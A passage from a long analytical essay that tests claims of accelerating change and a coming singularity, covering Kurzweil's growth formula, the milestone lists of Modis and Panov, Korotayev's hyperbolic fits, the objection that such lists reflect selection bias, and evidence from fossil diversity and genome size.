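Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that growth rates "remain finite" and repeated the point in 2005. In 2024 he called the word "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to comprehend such a radical change. His Singularity is thus closer to Vinge's idea of a point beyond which prediction fails than to von Foerster's idea of a population that becomes infinite. Kurzweil sometimes describes growth as nearly vertical, but how steep an exponential looks on an ordinary plot depends on the scale of the axes.

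In Kurzweil's formula, the doubling time of computing power falls gradually from fourteen months in 2000 to about eight months in 2045 and about four months in 2100, so nothing special happens in 2045. A plain hyperbola with the same doubling time in 2000 would have become infinite in 2002, because its doubling time is always half the time left until then.

The two kinds of growth can still be hard to tell apart from past data if the hyperbola is allowed to be steeper. Von Foerster's K/(t* − t)^k, with k = 26.25 instead of about 1 and a singular date t* in mid-2039, matches Kurzweil's formula exactly in 1900, 1950 and 2000. Between those years the two always differ by less than a factor of two, although both rise by more than fourteen powers of ten. A gap that small would be hard to see in the data Kurzweil fitted, which came from 49 very different calculators and computers. The doubling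 times show how abruptly the curves diverge after 2000.

| Year | Doubling time, Kurzweil's formula | Doubling time, singular curve |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1900 | 4.1 years | 3.6 years |
| 1950 | 2.2 years | 2.3 years |
| 2000 | 1.2 years | 1.0 years |
| 2030 | 10 months | 3 months |
| 2038 | 9 months | 2 weeks |
| 2045 | 8 months | Already infinite |

The 20th-century data alone thus give little reason to prefer a curve that stays finite. That choice rests mainly on Kurzweil's assumption about how knowledge and spending turn into computing power. The "Countdown to Singularity" charts in his 2005 book present a separate argument, based on the dates of milestones in evolution and history. They show a roughly straight line on double-logarithmic axes, as a hyperbola would.

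## Do the milestones of evolution and history converge on a date?

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" charts plot how long ago each milestone happened, from the formation of the Milky Way to the Internet, against the time until the next one. The gaps fall from billions of years to a few decades. If each gap is the same fraction of the one before, the gaps add up to a finite total, as the doubling times of a hyperbola do, so the milestones converge on a date. Kurzweil took his dates from another author, and others had noticed the pattern before him.

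### Three lists

The Australian economist and historian Graeme Snooks found the pattern in 1996, in the total mass of living things. *Big History or Big Theory?* (Snooks 2005) describes four "great waves" of life. Cells without a nucleus, such as blue-green algae, drove the first, which lasted about 2,000 million years. The wave of plants and animals lasted about 600 million years, the dinosaurs' wave 180 million and the mammals' wave 60 million. Each wave was about a third as long as the one before. If every later wave were exactly a third as long as its predecessor, all the later waves together would last 30 million years.

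Snooks wrote the rule as y = a(3^t − 1), where y is biomass and t is time, and called it exponential. The formula only works if t counts waves instead of years, because the waves keep getting shorter. He also extended the rule to human society, where he counts three technological revolutions, the Palaeolithic, the Neolithic and the Industrial. The rule fails badly when applied directly to these. The interval shrank about 200-fold instead of threefold, from about two million years between the first stone tools and farming to about 10,000 years between farming and the Industrial Revolution.

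Theodore Modis, a physicist who works as a business forecaster, compiled a much longer list. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) draws on 302 dates from 13 timelines, including Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the Encyclopaedia Britannica and a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, to which Modis added the dates himself. He sorted the dates into time periods that get longer further back, found that they clustered, and turned each cluster into one "canonical milestone". There are 28 of these, counting the Big Bang.

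A canonical date is therefore a kind of average of the dates of different events. Most of the timelines that mention the end of the dinosaurs put it about 65 million years ago, but it shares a cluster with the first primates and appears in the final list at 54.6 million. Milestones from the last hundred years have a different weakness, because each rests on a single entry. Of the twelve timelines by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, so Modis added a thirteenth of his own.

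Kurzweil's charts use this list. In *The Singularity Myth*, a hostile review of Kurzweil's book, Modis (2006) complains that all the data came from two of Modis's own articles. Kurzweil had counted 15 independent sources, but one of them was the average of 13 others.

Meanwhile, the physicist Alexander Panov was working on a similar list at Moscow State University. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, names 19 "biospheric revolutions", numbered 0 to 18. He took the prehuman ones from the literature on fossils, and for human history he followed the periods that the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza had used. He admits that no exact method exists for selecting such events, but thinks each date could move by up to 30% without harming the analysis.

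Some events appear in both lists, often with quite different dates:

| Event | Canonical milestones (years ago) | Biospheric revolutions (years ago) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 4 billion |
| Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal types | 430 million | 570 million |
| End of the dinosaurs | 54.6 million | 66 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.5–2 million |
| Use of fire | 325,000 | 700,000 |
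| Farming | 11,000 | 9,000–12,000 |
| Writing and early states | 4,907 | 5,000–6,000 |
| Greek city states, Buddha | 2,437 | 2,750 |
| Printing | 539 | 500 |
| Steam power and mechanised industry | 225 | 170 |
| Nuclear energy and the transistor; the information revolution | 50 | 50 |

### A law of shrinking intervals

Panov's scaling law makes the time left until a singular date t* shrink by the same factor α from each revolution to the next:

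$$t^*-t_n=\frac{T}{\alpha^n}.$$

Here tₙ is the date of revolution n, and T is the time from the origin of life to t*. Suppose that α is 2 and that milestones happen 4,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years before t*. The gaps between them are 2,000, 1,000 and 500 years. Each gap is half the time left when it begins, so the milestone rate, which is one divided by the gap, equals 2/(t* − t). For any other α, the gap is a fraction 1 − 1/α of the time left, which gives

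$$\text{milestone rate}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\cdot\frac{1}{t^*-t}.$$

So Panov's law, though stated in terms of dates, means that the rate at which milestones happen grows hyperbolically. The total number of milestones so far grows much more slowly. When α is 2, each tenfold drop in the time left adds only about 3.3 milestones.

Panov fitted the law to his 19 dates and found α = 2.67 ± 0.15 and t* = 2004 ± 15 years. A straight line through the dates on his logarithmic plot comes within a factor of two of each one. The worst fit is farming, which the line puts at about 19,000 years ago instead of roughly 10,000.

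Panov calls this a description of the facts, not a theory of evolution, and warns against using it for serious predictions of the far future. But he does extend it one step back from the origin of life, where it implies that the chemical evolution leading to life took five to seven billion years. Earth had at most about 200 million years for this, so Panov suggests that the chemistry took place on older planets and that life reached Earth through space. It seems at least as likely that the law doesn't hold before life began.

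Modis had fitted the same kind of curve, although he called it exponential. In his fit, the gap between milestones shrinks by a factor of about 2.1 each time. The next milestone was due in 13.4 years, and the ones after that would follow at intervals of 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years. All future milestones would fit into less than 26 years, so people still alive in 2026 would have seen "all the change that can ever take place". Modis found this absurd. He preferred a logistic curve, in which milestones soon become rarer and which fitted slightly better. In his update of the 2002 article, Modis finds none of the three milestones that the converging trend implied for 2008, 2015 and 2018.

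### Was Kurzweil's curve exponential?

Kurzweil also described the acceleration as exponential, writing in *Exploring the 'Singularity'* that technological change is "happening at an exponential rate" (Kurzweil, 2003). The Russian researcher Andrey Korotayev argues that Kurzweil misread his own charts. The 2005 book shows the countdown once with a logarithmic scale on one axis and twice with logarithmic scales on both. An exponential would be straight in the first version and curved in the other two. The milestones instead form a curve in the first and a straight line in the other two, as a hyperbola would.

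Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, is surprised that Kurzweil missed this. Only a few pages after the charts, Kurzweil explains what a mathematical singularity is and illustrates it with a hyperbola, which is the same curve as in the countdown, rotated by 180 degrees. To make the resemblance easier to see, Korotayev follows Panov in plotting the milestone rate instead of the time to the next event.

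The difference is enormous over such long periods. On Korotayev's curve, milestones were about a billion years apart two billion years ago and about a century apart around 1829. If the rate had risen exponentially between those dates, it would have doubled every 86 million years, and milestones would already have been about a century apart five million years ago, before there were any humans. In Modis's list, the gap at that time is 2.9 million years.

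Kurzweil is right that the pattern is exponential in one sense. Modis numbered the milestones and plotted the rate against the number, and each step multiplied the rate by about the same factor. But the steps take less and less time, so the same data follow a hyperbola when plotted against the date. Kurzweil's two arguments therefore conflict, because his equations for computing power stay finite at every date, while the simplest curve through his milestones becomes infinite within a few decades.

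### Korotayev's fits

Korotayev calculated the milestone rate for both lists and then searched for the singular date that gave the best fit to

$$\text{milestone rate}=\frac{C}{(t^*-t)^\beta}.$$

This has the form of the doomsday equation, with β in place of k, so β = 1 again gives a plain hyperbola. He left the Big Bang out of Modis's list, as Kurzweil had done. He took the dates for Panov's list from an earlier Russian version, using the midpoint wherever Panov gave a range. R² in the table is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for.

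| List | C | β | Singular date t* | R² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Canonical milestones | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Biospheric revolutions | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |

Since β is so close to 1, Korotayev drops it and writes the two curves as 2.054/(2029 − t) and 1.886/(2027 − t). The first curve closely fits the gap after the Industrial Revolution, which Modis dates to 1775. With 254 years left until 2029, the next milestone should have come after 254/2.054, or about 124 years. Modis puts it 125 years later, with modern physics, the car and the aeroplane. The match is looser elsewhere. For example, the curve gives 1.1 million years between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens*, while the list gives 1.6 million.

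The constant C matters less than the other two results because it mostly reflects how finely an author divides history. Listing more milestones over the same period gives a larger C. A β near 1 is more interesting because it means that the wait for the next milestone was about the same fraction of the time left until the convergence date, both when early cells were evolving and in the age of steam.

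### How much does the agreement count for?

The best reason to take the curves seriously is that Modis and Panov found nearly the same one without knowing of each other's work. Korotayev asked both about this, and Panov had first read Modis's article in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Modis used 11 sources, all in English, and Panov used 30, most of them in Russian, with none in common. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match closely. If the pattern depended on which events were chosen, lists this different should not have produced such similar curves.

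Korotayev at first had "serious doubts" about both lists and objected to the accuracy, selection and dating of their events. He changed his mind when he saw how similar the fits were. He was even more impressed that von Foerster's population equation has almost the same exponent and singularity date.

The later part of Panov's list is not fully independent evidence, though, because its human milestones follow Diakonov and Kapitza, who had both already argued that history accelerates in this way. Diakonov wrote of a coming "singularity of history". Kapitza had proposed that successive periods of human evolution shrink by a factor of 2.5 to 3, which includes Panov's 2.67, and he used von Foerster's equation in his own work on population. Even if two lists draw on different sources, their authors could also share a bias, such as remembering recent events in more detail.

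The near-identical dates are weaker evidence than the similar shapes. Korotayev himself writes in a note that they involve "a very high degree of coincidence". The fit barely distinguishes between dates decades apart. Repeating his regression on Panov's list with the singular date fixed at 2045 lowers R² by less than 0.0001, and fixing the date at 2080 lowers R² by about 0.0003.

The date also depends on the method. Panov's fit to much the same dates gave 2004, and 2027 lies outside his margin of error. In his law, a revolution's date depends on its number in the list, so adding or leaving out one event renumbers all the later ones. Korotayev's calculation uses only the gap between neighbouring events, so a missing event distorts only one of his points.

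Other attempts widen the range of dates. According to Korotayev, the historian Henry Adams calculated in 1909 that history would reach its singular point in 1921, or in 2025 by a second version. Sergey Grinchenko arrived at 1981. The Russian scholar Akop Nazaretyan claimed that researchers had reached a "nearly unanimous" result of around the middle of the 21st century, citing Snooks, Panov and Kurzweil. Korotayev objects that Snooks never calculated a singular date, that Panov's was 2004 and that Kurzweil did not extrapolate a hyperbola.

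Very high values of R² are also less impressive than they look on such long scales. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, Korotayev (2024) applies a similar method to the epochs of the early universe, which become longer with time, and gets an R² of 0.999996. Much of this fit follows from using each epoch's midpoint as its date. When an epoch is much longer than everything before it, its midpoint falls at about half its length, so the rate is about 0.5 divided by the date, no matter what happened during the epoch. For example, one epoch lasts from 1,000 seconds to 18,000 years after the Big Bang, so its length is about 18,000 years and its midpoint is at about 9,000 years. The milestone fits don't use midpoints and so avoid this particular problem, but an R² close to 1 over many powers of ten is clearly not enough to establish a law of nature.

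The match with von Foerster's equation also needs some care, because one curve describes the growth of population and the other the rate of milestones. Korotayev cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin to connect them. Between successive revolutions in human history, population grew about 2.5 to 2.8 times, which is close to the factor by which the intervals shrank. But this follows automatically if both curves are hyperbolas with the same singular date. When the time left falls to 1/2.67 of its previous value, a population equal to C/(t* − t) must grow 2.67 times. The calculation therefore adds little evidence beyond the two fits. The connection could still be real, for instance if more people have more ideas and so bring the next revolution sooner, though that could not explain the acceleration over the billions of years before humans.

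Korotayev thinks the acceleration has already given way to a slowdown. Panov, LePoire and colleagues likewise argue in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity* that evolution cannot reach the singular point and must change course before it.

The last canonical milestone dates to 1995, so the years since then allow a rough test. By Korotayev's curve, the next milestones were due around 2012, 2020 and 2024. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) gives a new list of 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to artificial intelligence. The only one after the Internet is a combination of AI, big data and social media, which Modis dates to 2023. That gap of 28 years is shorter than the 46 years before the Internet, so milestones are still speeding up by his count, but the gap expected from the curve was only about 17 years. Taken alone, a 28-year gap would move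 the singular date from 2029 to the early 2050s.

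## Could the milestone pattern come from how the lists are made?

The milestone pattern could come largely from how the lists are made. People remember recent events in more detail than distant ones and divide them more finely, so a list of major events tends to get denser towards its author's time even if nothing has sped up. If the density rises in one particular way, the list produces the same hyperbola as the published lists, and the singularity falls in the year of writing.

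### Two made-up lists

Imagine an author in 1900 who picks milestones so that each is half as old as the one before, and another who does the same in 2000. With rounded dates, they might choose these:

| Years before writing | Author in 1900 | Author in 2000 |
|---:|---|---|
| 6,400 | First metal tools (4500 BC) | First metal tools (4400 BC) |
| 3,200 | Ironworking (1300 BC) | Ironworking (1200 BC) |
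| 1,600 | Christianity in the Roman Empire (300) | Decline of Rome (400) |
| 800 | First universities (1100) | Spread of universities (1200) |
| 400 | Printing, voyages to America (1500) | Modern science (1600) |
| 200 | Newton's physics (1700) | Steam power (1800) |
| 100 | Steam power (1800) | Electricity and cars (1900) |
| 50 | Railways and the telegraph (1850) | Nuclear energy, the transistor (1950) |
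| 25 | Telephone and electric light (1875) | Personal computers (1975) |

Neither list looks unreasonable. In the first, the gaps between milestones fall from 3,200 years to 25, and each gap is half the time left until 1900. The milestone rate is therefore 2/(1900 − t), a perfect hyperbola that becomes infinite in 1900. The rate for the second list is 2/(2000 − t). Both lists could be based on the same facts. The second merges the railways, the telegraph and the telephone into neighbouring milestones, which leaves room for the 20th century.

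Other spacings work too. If each milestone is 1/q times as old as the one before, and the author writes in year w, then

$$\text{milestone rate}=\frac{q}{q-1}\cdot\frac{1}{w-t}.$$

This is Panov's law of shrinking intervals, with the year of writing in place of the singular date. It holds approximately for any list that has about the same number of events in each tenfold range of age. The canonical milestones come close to this. Ages from 100 years to ten billion years cover eight such ranges. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) gives a version of the list in which six of the ranges contain three milestones each, one contains four and one contains two.

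The same evenness explains why the fitted exponent β is so close to 1. If β were 1.1, the oldest of the eight factors of ten would have only about a fifth as many milestones as the most recent. A β near 1 is another way of describing a list that spreads its milestones evenly over a logarithmic time scale, so it needs no separate explanation.

### Is the singularity always near?

An early version of this objection came from a blogger, Kevin Drum, who noticed that one of Kurzweil's countdown charts stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Drum extended the line to the previous month and read off that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. The technology writer Kevin Kelly took this further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kelly argued that such a chart points to "now" whenever someone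 draws it, and that Benjamin Franklin would have seen a singularity coming in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but any other year would do.)

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He wrote that a straight line can be extended only if time runs along an ordinary axis, and that the charts are meant only to show that acceleration has happened. He is right that the line can't be extended, since an axis that counts years before the present can't show the future. But then the charts can't be used as a countdown to the singularity either. The selection objection is to the remaining claim, that the lists show past acceleration.

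Kelly's argument also has a gap, because a logarithmic axis doesn't force the points onto a straight line. If the milestone rate had been heading for infinity in 2029, an unbiased author in 1800 would have found the latest milestones more than a century apart, and the chart would have levelled off. Franklin would have seen a singularity only if the milestones on his list had crowded towards his own time.

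The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber gives a reason why the pattern might come from how the lists are made. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2007), he first builds a list that converges on 2040. He takes a lifetime as 80 years and finds important developments 512 lifetimes before 2040, then 256, 128 and so on, from the spread of modern humans out of Africa to the World Wide Web. He allows each date an error of not much more than 10%. Some entries are very broad. The one for about 1400 covers a Eurasian empire that must be the Mongols', the Reformation and the beginning of the Scientific Revolution, which are spread over more than two centuries.

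Schmidhuber then warns that he may have picked out the patterns in the list that suit him, since he was born in 1963 and would like to see 2040. He imagines a historian in 1525 who dates Western printing to 1444, the rediscovery of America to 48 years later and the Reformation to 24 years after that. If the gaps kept halving, history would converge in 1540.

His explanation is that people, and perhaps whole societies, give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. The period from two to four lifetimes ago gets about as much memory as the period from four to eight. If the number of events on a list is proportional to this memory, the events will be equally spaced, as in the made-up lists. Schmidhuber also mentions a steeper rule, under which everything older than n years shares memory proportional to 1/n. The milestone rate would then rise with the inverse square of age,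 so β would be 2, which doesn't fit the published lists. Fading memory therefore produces a plain hyperbola only if it fades at the right rate, and he offers no measurements of memory to show that it does. In an update of the paper, Schmidhuber (2012) still asks whether the pattern is a by-product of memory.

Modis, who compiled the canonical milestones, has conceded the possibility too. In an afterthought to his 2012 chapter, he recalls a woman telling him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He wonders whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will in a thousand years. He writes that fewer distant events stand out in collective memory, and that this "by itself would suffice to explain the exponential pattern" of the milestones.

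### How strong is the statistical evidence?

Kurzweil's charts plot each event's age and the time until the next event, both of which come from the same dates. The gap between two neighbouring events is the difference between their ages, so it can never be larger than the older age. If a list has a few events for every factor of ten in age, the gap will usually be a sizeable fraction of the age, and the points have to fall near a straight line.

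Twenty-seven dates scattered at random on a logarithmic time scale, from ten billion years ago to five years ago, will typically give a fit with an R² of about 0.97, even though they don't stand for any events. The trend comes entirely from the logarithmic scatter, which is what a fading memory would produce.

The real lists do much better than this, with an R² of about 0.999, because their spacing is far more even than chance would make it. The way people build such lists can explain at least some of the evenness. For example, Modis merged each cluster of dates into one milestone, which removed most of the short gaps. An author who wants milestones of similar importance may also combine events that seem too close together and look for one to fill a long gap.

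Modis also objects to R², which Kurzweil prints on his exponential fits as a mark of quality. A steep line and a nearly flat one have a perfect correlation of 1, although one is a terrible description of the other. This matters less for Korotayev, who estimated the slope from the data. But even in his fit to the canonical milestones, where R² is 0.9989, the curve typically misses the length of a gap by about 20%. Such misses barely lower R² because they are tiny compared with the range from decades to billions of years.

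The singular date is the least certain part of the fit. The next table shows how the time left at each milestone changes if the date moves from 2029 to 2129.

| Canonical milestone | Years left until 2029 | Increase if the date is 2129 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cambrian explosion | 430 million | 0.00002% |
| Farming | 11,000 | 0.9% |
| Printing | 568 | 18% |
| Steam engine | 254 | 39% |
| Nuclear energy and the transistor | 79 | 127% |

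The date therefore rests on a handful of milestones since the Renaissance, and these are the ones that an author's own viewpoint affects most.

If the selection objection is right, the singularity date should be about 2000, which Modis took as the present. Repeating Korotayev's regression with the date fixed at 2000 lowers R² only from 0.9989 to 0.9986. Nearly all of this drop comes from the last gap, the 45 years or so between the nuclear age and the Internet, which is too long for a hyperbola that ends in 2000. Without that gap, 2000 fits at least as well as 2029. The data therefore can't distinguish a real singularity in the late 2020s from a list whose milestones cluster near its author's time.

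### What counts as one milestone?

The biologist PZ Myers went through one of Kurzweil's charts event by event on Freethought Blogs and called it "bogus through and through". The chart treats printing and the experimental method as a single event, as it does writing and the wheel. Splitting these pairs would push points far below the line. For example, if printing and the rediscovery of America counted as separate events, Schmidhuber's Renaissance dates would put them 48 years apart, but Korotayev's curve requires a gap of about 285 years after printing.

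Myers also noticed that the biological groups on the chart get smaller towards the present, from a class (mammals) to a superfamily (apes), a family, a species and finally a subspecies, *Homo sapiens sapiens*. If the origin of a species is a major event, the chart should include countless earlier ones. Myers asks whether cows are also approaching a singularity, since a timeline of the smaller and smaller groups leading to modern cattle would appear to accelerate as well.

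The cow comparison works well against the part of the chart before stone tools. It is less convincing for later human history, because cows have no later milestones comparable to writing or the steam engine. Myers accepts that human culture has allowed faster change, but he objects that the chart measures "the proximity of the familiar", so it can't show how much faster.

Myers also objects that the chart leaves out several stone-tool traditions, including the Acheulean and the Mousterian, as well as metal smelting and vaccination. Panov's list includes both the Acheulean and the Mousterian, yet it gives nearly the same curve as the canonical milestones. The pattern may be strong enough to hold for a different choice of events, or the events may hardly matter as long as their dates have the right spacing.

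A mix-up in the canonical list illustrates the second reading. The original version dates techniques for starting fire to 19,200 years ago and farming to 11,000 years ago. A popular version put farming at 19,200, which Korotayev regards as a misprint, but the 2012 version also puts farming at 19,200 and moves fire-starting to 11,000. The error shifts farming, one of the largest changes in human history, by about 8,000 years without affecting the fit, because the curve uses only the dates.

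### Do independent lists answer the objection?

Kurzweil's main defence is that his combined chart uses 15 lists rather than one person's choices. But Modis, who had assembled the data, writes that only 12 of the 15 were independent. The other three were an average that Kurzweil had added, Paul Boyer's list and Modis's own, and the last two drew heavily on the twelve. One of the twelve was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Most of the lists also covered only a limited period, so which events counted as important depended on which specialist had written about that period.

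Schmidhuber points out that the historians behind the twelve lists are all contemporary and may share a bias. The dated works among Modis's sources appeared between 1980 and 2000. Twelve independent lists would be good evidence that Kurzweil didn't invent the pattern, but they wouldn't rule out a shared bias.

Panov's list is a better reply because it shares no sources with Modis's, so copying is very unlikely to explain their agreement. But Panov's sources date from 1970 to 2004 in the editions he used, so both men looked back from about the year 2000. Two people working independently, each listing a few events for each constant-factor increase in age, would choose different events and still get a β near 1 and a singular date near the present. The agreement that persuaded Korotayev is therefore about as likely if the pattern comes from selection as if it is real.

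History may still have accelerated even if this objection is right. Population and economic output can show acceleration without anyone deciding what counts as a milestone. The objection also has no bearing on whether AI could bring an abrupt change. In 2026, a reader raised such changes in a comment on Kelly's essay, and Kelly agreed that one could come "any day now".

### What would a fair test look like?

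Researchers could test this by fixing the criteria for a milestone before collecting any dates. A milestone might be a change that affects a certain share of all living species, or a certain share of humanity. Any time limit on the change would have to be the same number of years in every period, because a limit defined as a fraction of the time since the last milestone began would assume the pattern being tested. People who don't know the hypothesis should apply the criteria and also draw up a timeline for another lineage, such as cattle, as a control.

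Old lists would allow an even more direct test. One could fit a hyperbola to the major events in histories written in 1500, 1700, 1800 and 1900. The singular dates should all fall in roughly the same period if the acceleration is real, but should be later for later histories if it comes from selection. Early authors didn't know how old life is, but this would matter little because events before farming barely affect the date. Cutting off a modern list at 1800 wouldn't work, because a modern author chose the earlier events too.

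Nobody seems to have carried out either test on these lists, though a few older forecasts come close to the second. In 1909, Henry Adams gave two dates, 1921 and 2025. Only 1921 is suspiciously close to the year he was writing, but he got both dates by assuming a rule for how quickly the phases of history shorten, not by fitting a long list. In 1983, the astronomer Gerald Hawkins published a list of "mindsteps", advances in how people understand their place in the cosmos. According to *Accelerating change*, his equation put the next one in 2021, with two more at shorter intervals after it. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, under which the steps would converge around 1983. But Hawkins had only five past steps, so one or two gaps largely determined the forecast.

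Modis's 2026 list allows a small comparison with his own first list. The singular date, calculated from only the latest gap between milestones, has moved later by almost as many years as have passed since the first list. We would expect this if the pattern came from how milestones are selected, but also if a real acceleration had begun to slow down.

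## Has biological evolution itself sped up?

Biological evolution may have sped up by some measures, but less regularly than the milestone lists imply, and none of these measures becomes infinite in the 21st century. Researchers have mainly measured the number of kinds of animals in the fossil record and the amount of working DNA in the most complex organisms of each period. Neither measure requires deciding which events were important, but both involve other choices that affect the result.

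### Marine life since the Cambrian

The biodiversity model began with two graphs at a 2005 conference near Moscow. One showed the population of China from 700 BC to 1851, and the other the number of genera (groups of closely related species) of marine animals over the last 542 million years. Korotayev, Markov and Grinin recall in *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* that the two curves looked strikingly alike. Korotayev and the palaeontologist Alexander Markov then tried fitting von Foerster's hyperbola to the fossil data.

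*The dynamics of Phanerozoic marine animal diversity* (Markov and Korotayev, 2007) reports that a hyperbolic model fitted the diversity data "far better" than the usual exponential and logistic models. The next table gives the exponential and hyperbolic fits from *Biological and Social Phases of Big History and Universal Evolution* (Grinin, Markov and Korotayev, 2025).

| What is counted | R², exponential | R², hyperbolic | Singular date (million years from now) |
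|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Marine genera | 0.463 | 0.854 | 37 |
| Marine species | 0.51 | 0.91 | 35 |
| Land genera | 0.86 | 0.94 | 29 |
| All genera | 0.67 | 0.95 | 30 |

Both models have two adjustable constants, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the singular dates are about 30 million years away, whereas the milestone curves become infinite in the 2020s. The next doubling on the marine curve would take over 18 million years. Singular dates from fits of this kind are also not very stable. For China, the date is 1915 using data up to 1851, and 2050 using data up to 2003.

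The proposed explanation is a feedback between the number of genera and the stability of their communities. In a community with more genera, a species that becomes rare is more likely to recover, for instance because its predators decline while its food becomes more plentiful. Fewer genera then die out, so diversity grows faster. New species may also create niches for further species, much as inventions make room for more people in models of human population.

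Korotayev, Markov and Grinin, in *Mathematical Modeling of Biological & Social Phases of Big History*, write this as two equations. N is the total number of genera, X is the average number in one community, and a and b are constants:

$$\frac{dN}{dt}=aNX,\qquad \frac{dX}{dt}=bNX.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dN/dX = a/b, so N and X rise in proportion. Once both are well above their starting values, X is roughly (b/a)N, and the first equation becomes dN/dt = bN², which is hyperbolic growth. If X stayed constant instead, N would grow exponentially. The model therefore depends on communities having become much richer.

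The fossil evidence for the feedback is mixed. Korotayev and colleagues find that net growth, the number of new genera minus the number lost, follows the square of the number of existing genera more closely than the number itself. But they write that the shape of the curve comes mostly from differences in the average growth rate, which was low in the Palaeozoic, moderate in the Mesozoic and high in the Cenozoic. The rate rose in the Mesozoic mainly because fewer genera went extinct, and in the Cenozoic largely because more new ones appeared, so a single feedback loop would have had to work in two different ways.

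### What happens when the fossil counts are corrected?

A bigger problem is that palaeontologists have more fossils from some periods than from others. Younger rocks are more often accessible and well preserved, so they can yield more genera even if no more existed at the time. Researchers often correct for this by comparing samples of equal size from each period.

Alroy, Aberhan and colleagues (2008), in *Phanerozoic trends in the global diversity of marine invertebrates*, estimated past diversity from records representing 3.5 million specimens. Older methods gave the familiar steep rise towards the present. After correcting for sampling and counting more robustly, they found only a modest rise, with no clear trend after the middle of the Cretaceous, about 100 million years ago. Diversity in the Neogene, which began 23 million years ago, was less than twice that of the middle Palaeozoic.

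The fitted hyperbola for marine genera rises almost ninefold between those two periods. It also nearly quadruples over the last 100 million years, although the corrected data show no clear trend for that time. Most of the acceleration in the marine curve therefore seems to come from uneven sampling.

The correction also weakens the case for the proposed feedback. Alroy and colleagues find that the ratio of global to local diversity has changed little, as the two equations require. But local diversity didn't double either, so it can't have sped up growth nearly as much as a hyperbola requires. The corrected data cover only marine invertebrates, so they don't directly test the curve for land animals and plants, though an exponential fits that curve nearly as well as a hyperbola does.

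### Did genomes grow like computer chips?

The second measure is the length of the functional genome, meaning DNA that does something and doesn't merely repeat other DNA. Total DNA is a poor guide to complexity, since some single-celled organisms have far more of it than humans. Sharov (2006), in *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life*, estimated the functional part for five groups:

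| Group | Origin (billion years ago) | Functional genome (million base pairs) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Cells without a nucleus | 3.5 | 0.5 | Smallest known genomes, from parasites |
| Cells with a nucleus | 2 | 2.9 | Smallest known genome, from a parasite |
| Worms | 1 | 73 | 75% of one roundworm's genome |
| Fish | 0.5 | 133 | A third of a pufferfish's genome |
| Mammals | 0.125 | 480 | 15% of the genome |

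The points lie close to a straight line on a semi-logarithmic plot, so the growth looks exponential. In *Life Before Earth*, Sharov and Gordon (2013) compare this growth to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, and give a doubling time of 376 million years. They extend the line back to a single base pair and conclude that life began 9.7 ± 2.5 billion years ago. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so life would have had to arrive from space, as Panov also inferred from his biospheric revolutions.

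The doubling time of 376 million years doesn't quite match the date of 9.7 billion years ago. The line doubles about 28.7 times between one base pair and its present value, which would take 10.8 billion years at that rate. The 9.7-billion-year date requires a doubling time of about 340 million years, which is what the 2006 regression gives.

If the line is right, the percentage growth rate has stayed the same, so evolution has not sped up in the sense that matters for a singularity. Any acceleration would also make the origin of life harder to date this way, because slower early growth would mean that life took even longer to reach the complexity of bacteria. Sharov and Gordon accept that this would push its origin back towards the beginning of the universe.

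The journal published Sharov's paper together with its reviews, which are unusually blunt. Chris Adami, whose definition of complexity Sharov had used, called it "an example of how not to analyze data". He compared it to using his own marathon times, which also fell along a straight line, to predict when he would break the speed of sound. He also thought life must have begun with a jump to some minimum complexity instead of a few nucleotides, in which case the line can't be extended back to one base pair.

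Another reviewer, Eugene Koonin, pointed out that life consisted only of cells without a nucleus for its first 1.5 to 2 billion years, yet a single data point represents them. Nothing shows that their largest genomes grew during that time. Koonin thought an early burst of complexity followed by a long standstill was more likely. Sharov replied that slower growth in such cells would make life even older, and that a burst would have required a 100,000-fold increase within a few hundred million years, followed by only a thousandfold increase in the next 3.5 billion. The data can't rule out such a remarkable slowdown, because they contain nothing from before 3.5 billion years ago, and the extrapolated period is nearly twice as long as the period they cover.

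The choice of organisms also favours a steady rise. Sharov left out plants, partly because their functional genomes had grown more slowly than those of vertebrates and he wanted to follow the "best performing groups". Thale cress, for example, has about a third as much functional DNA as a mammal, although by his dates flowering plants and mammals appeared at about the same time.

*Earth before life* (Marzban et al., 2014) examines how dating errors affect the extrapolation. Such errors tend to flatten a fitted line, which moves the estimated origin of life further back. With an assumed typical error of 500 million years, the central estimate for the age of life is about 8.5 billion years, and the 95% interval just reaches the age of Earth. The data are therefore compatible with life having begun on Earth, but they aren't evidence for it. The other objections weaken the extrapolation more,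 because they apply even if every date is correct.

### Nine genomes and two opposite answers

Markov and Korotayev, with Valery Anisimov, also tested whether genomes had grown faster than exponentially. They compared nine nested groups, from all living things through animals and vertebrates to primates. They estimated how much DNA each group's members can't do without by taking the smallest known genome in the group, excluding parasites and symbionts that live inside cells. The estimate rises from 1.3 million base pairs in a marine bacterium to 2.2 billion in a titi monkey.

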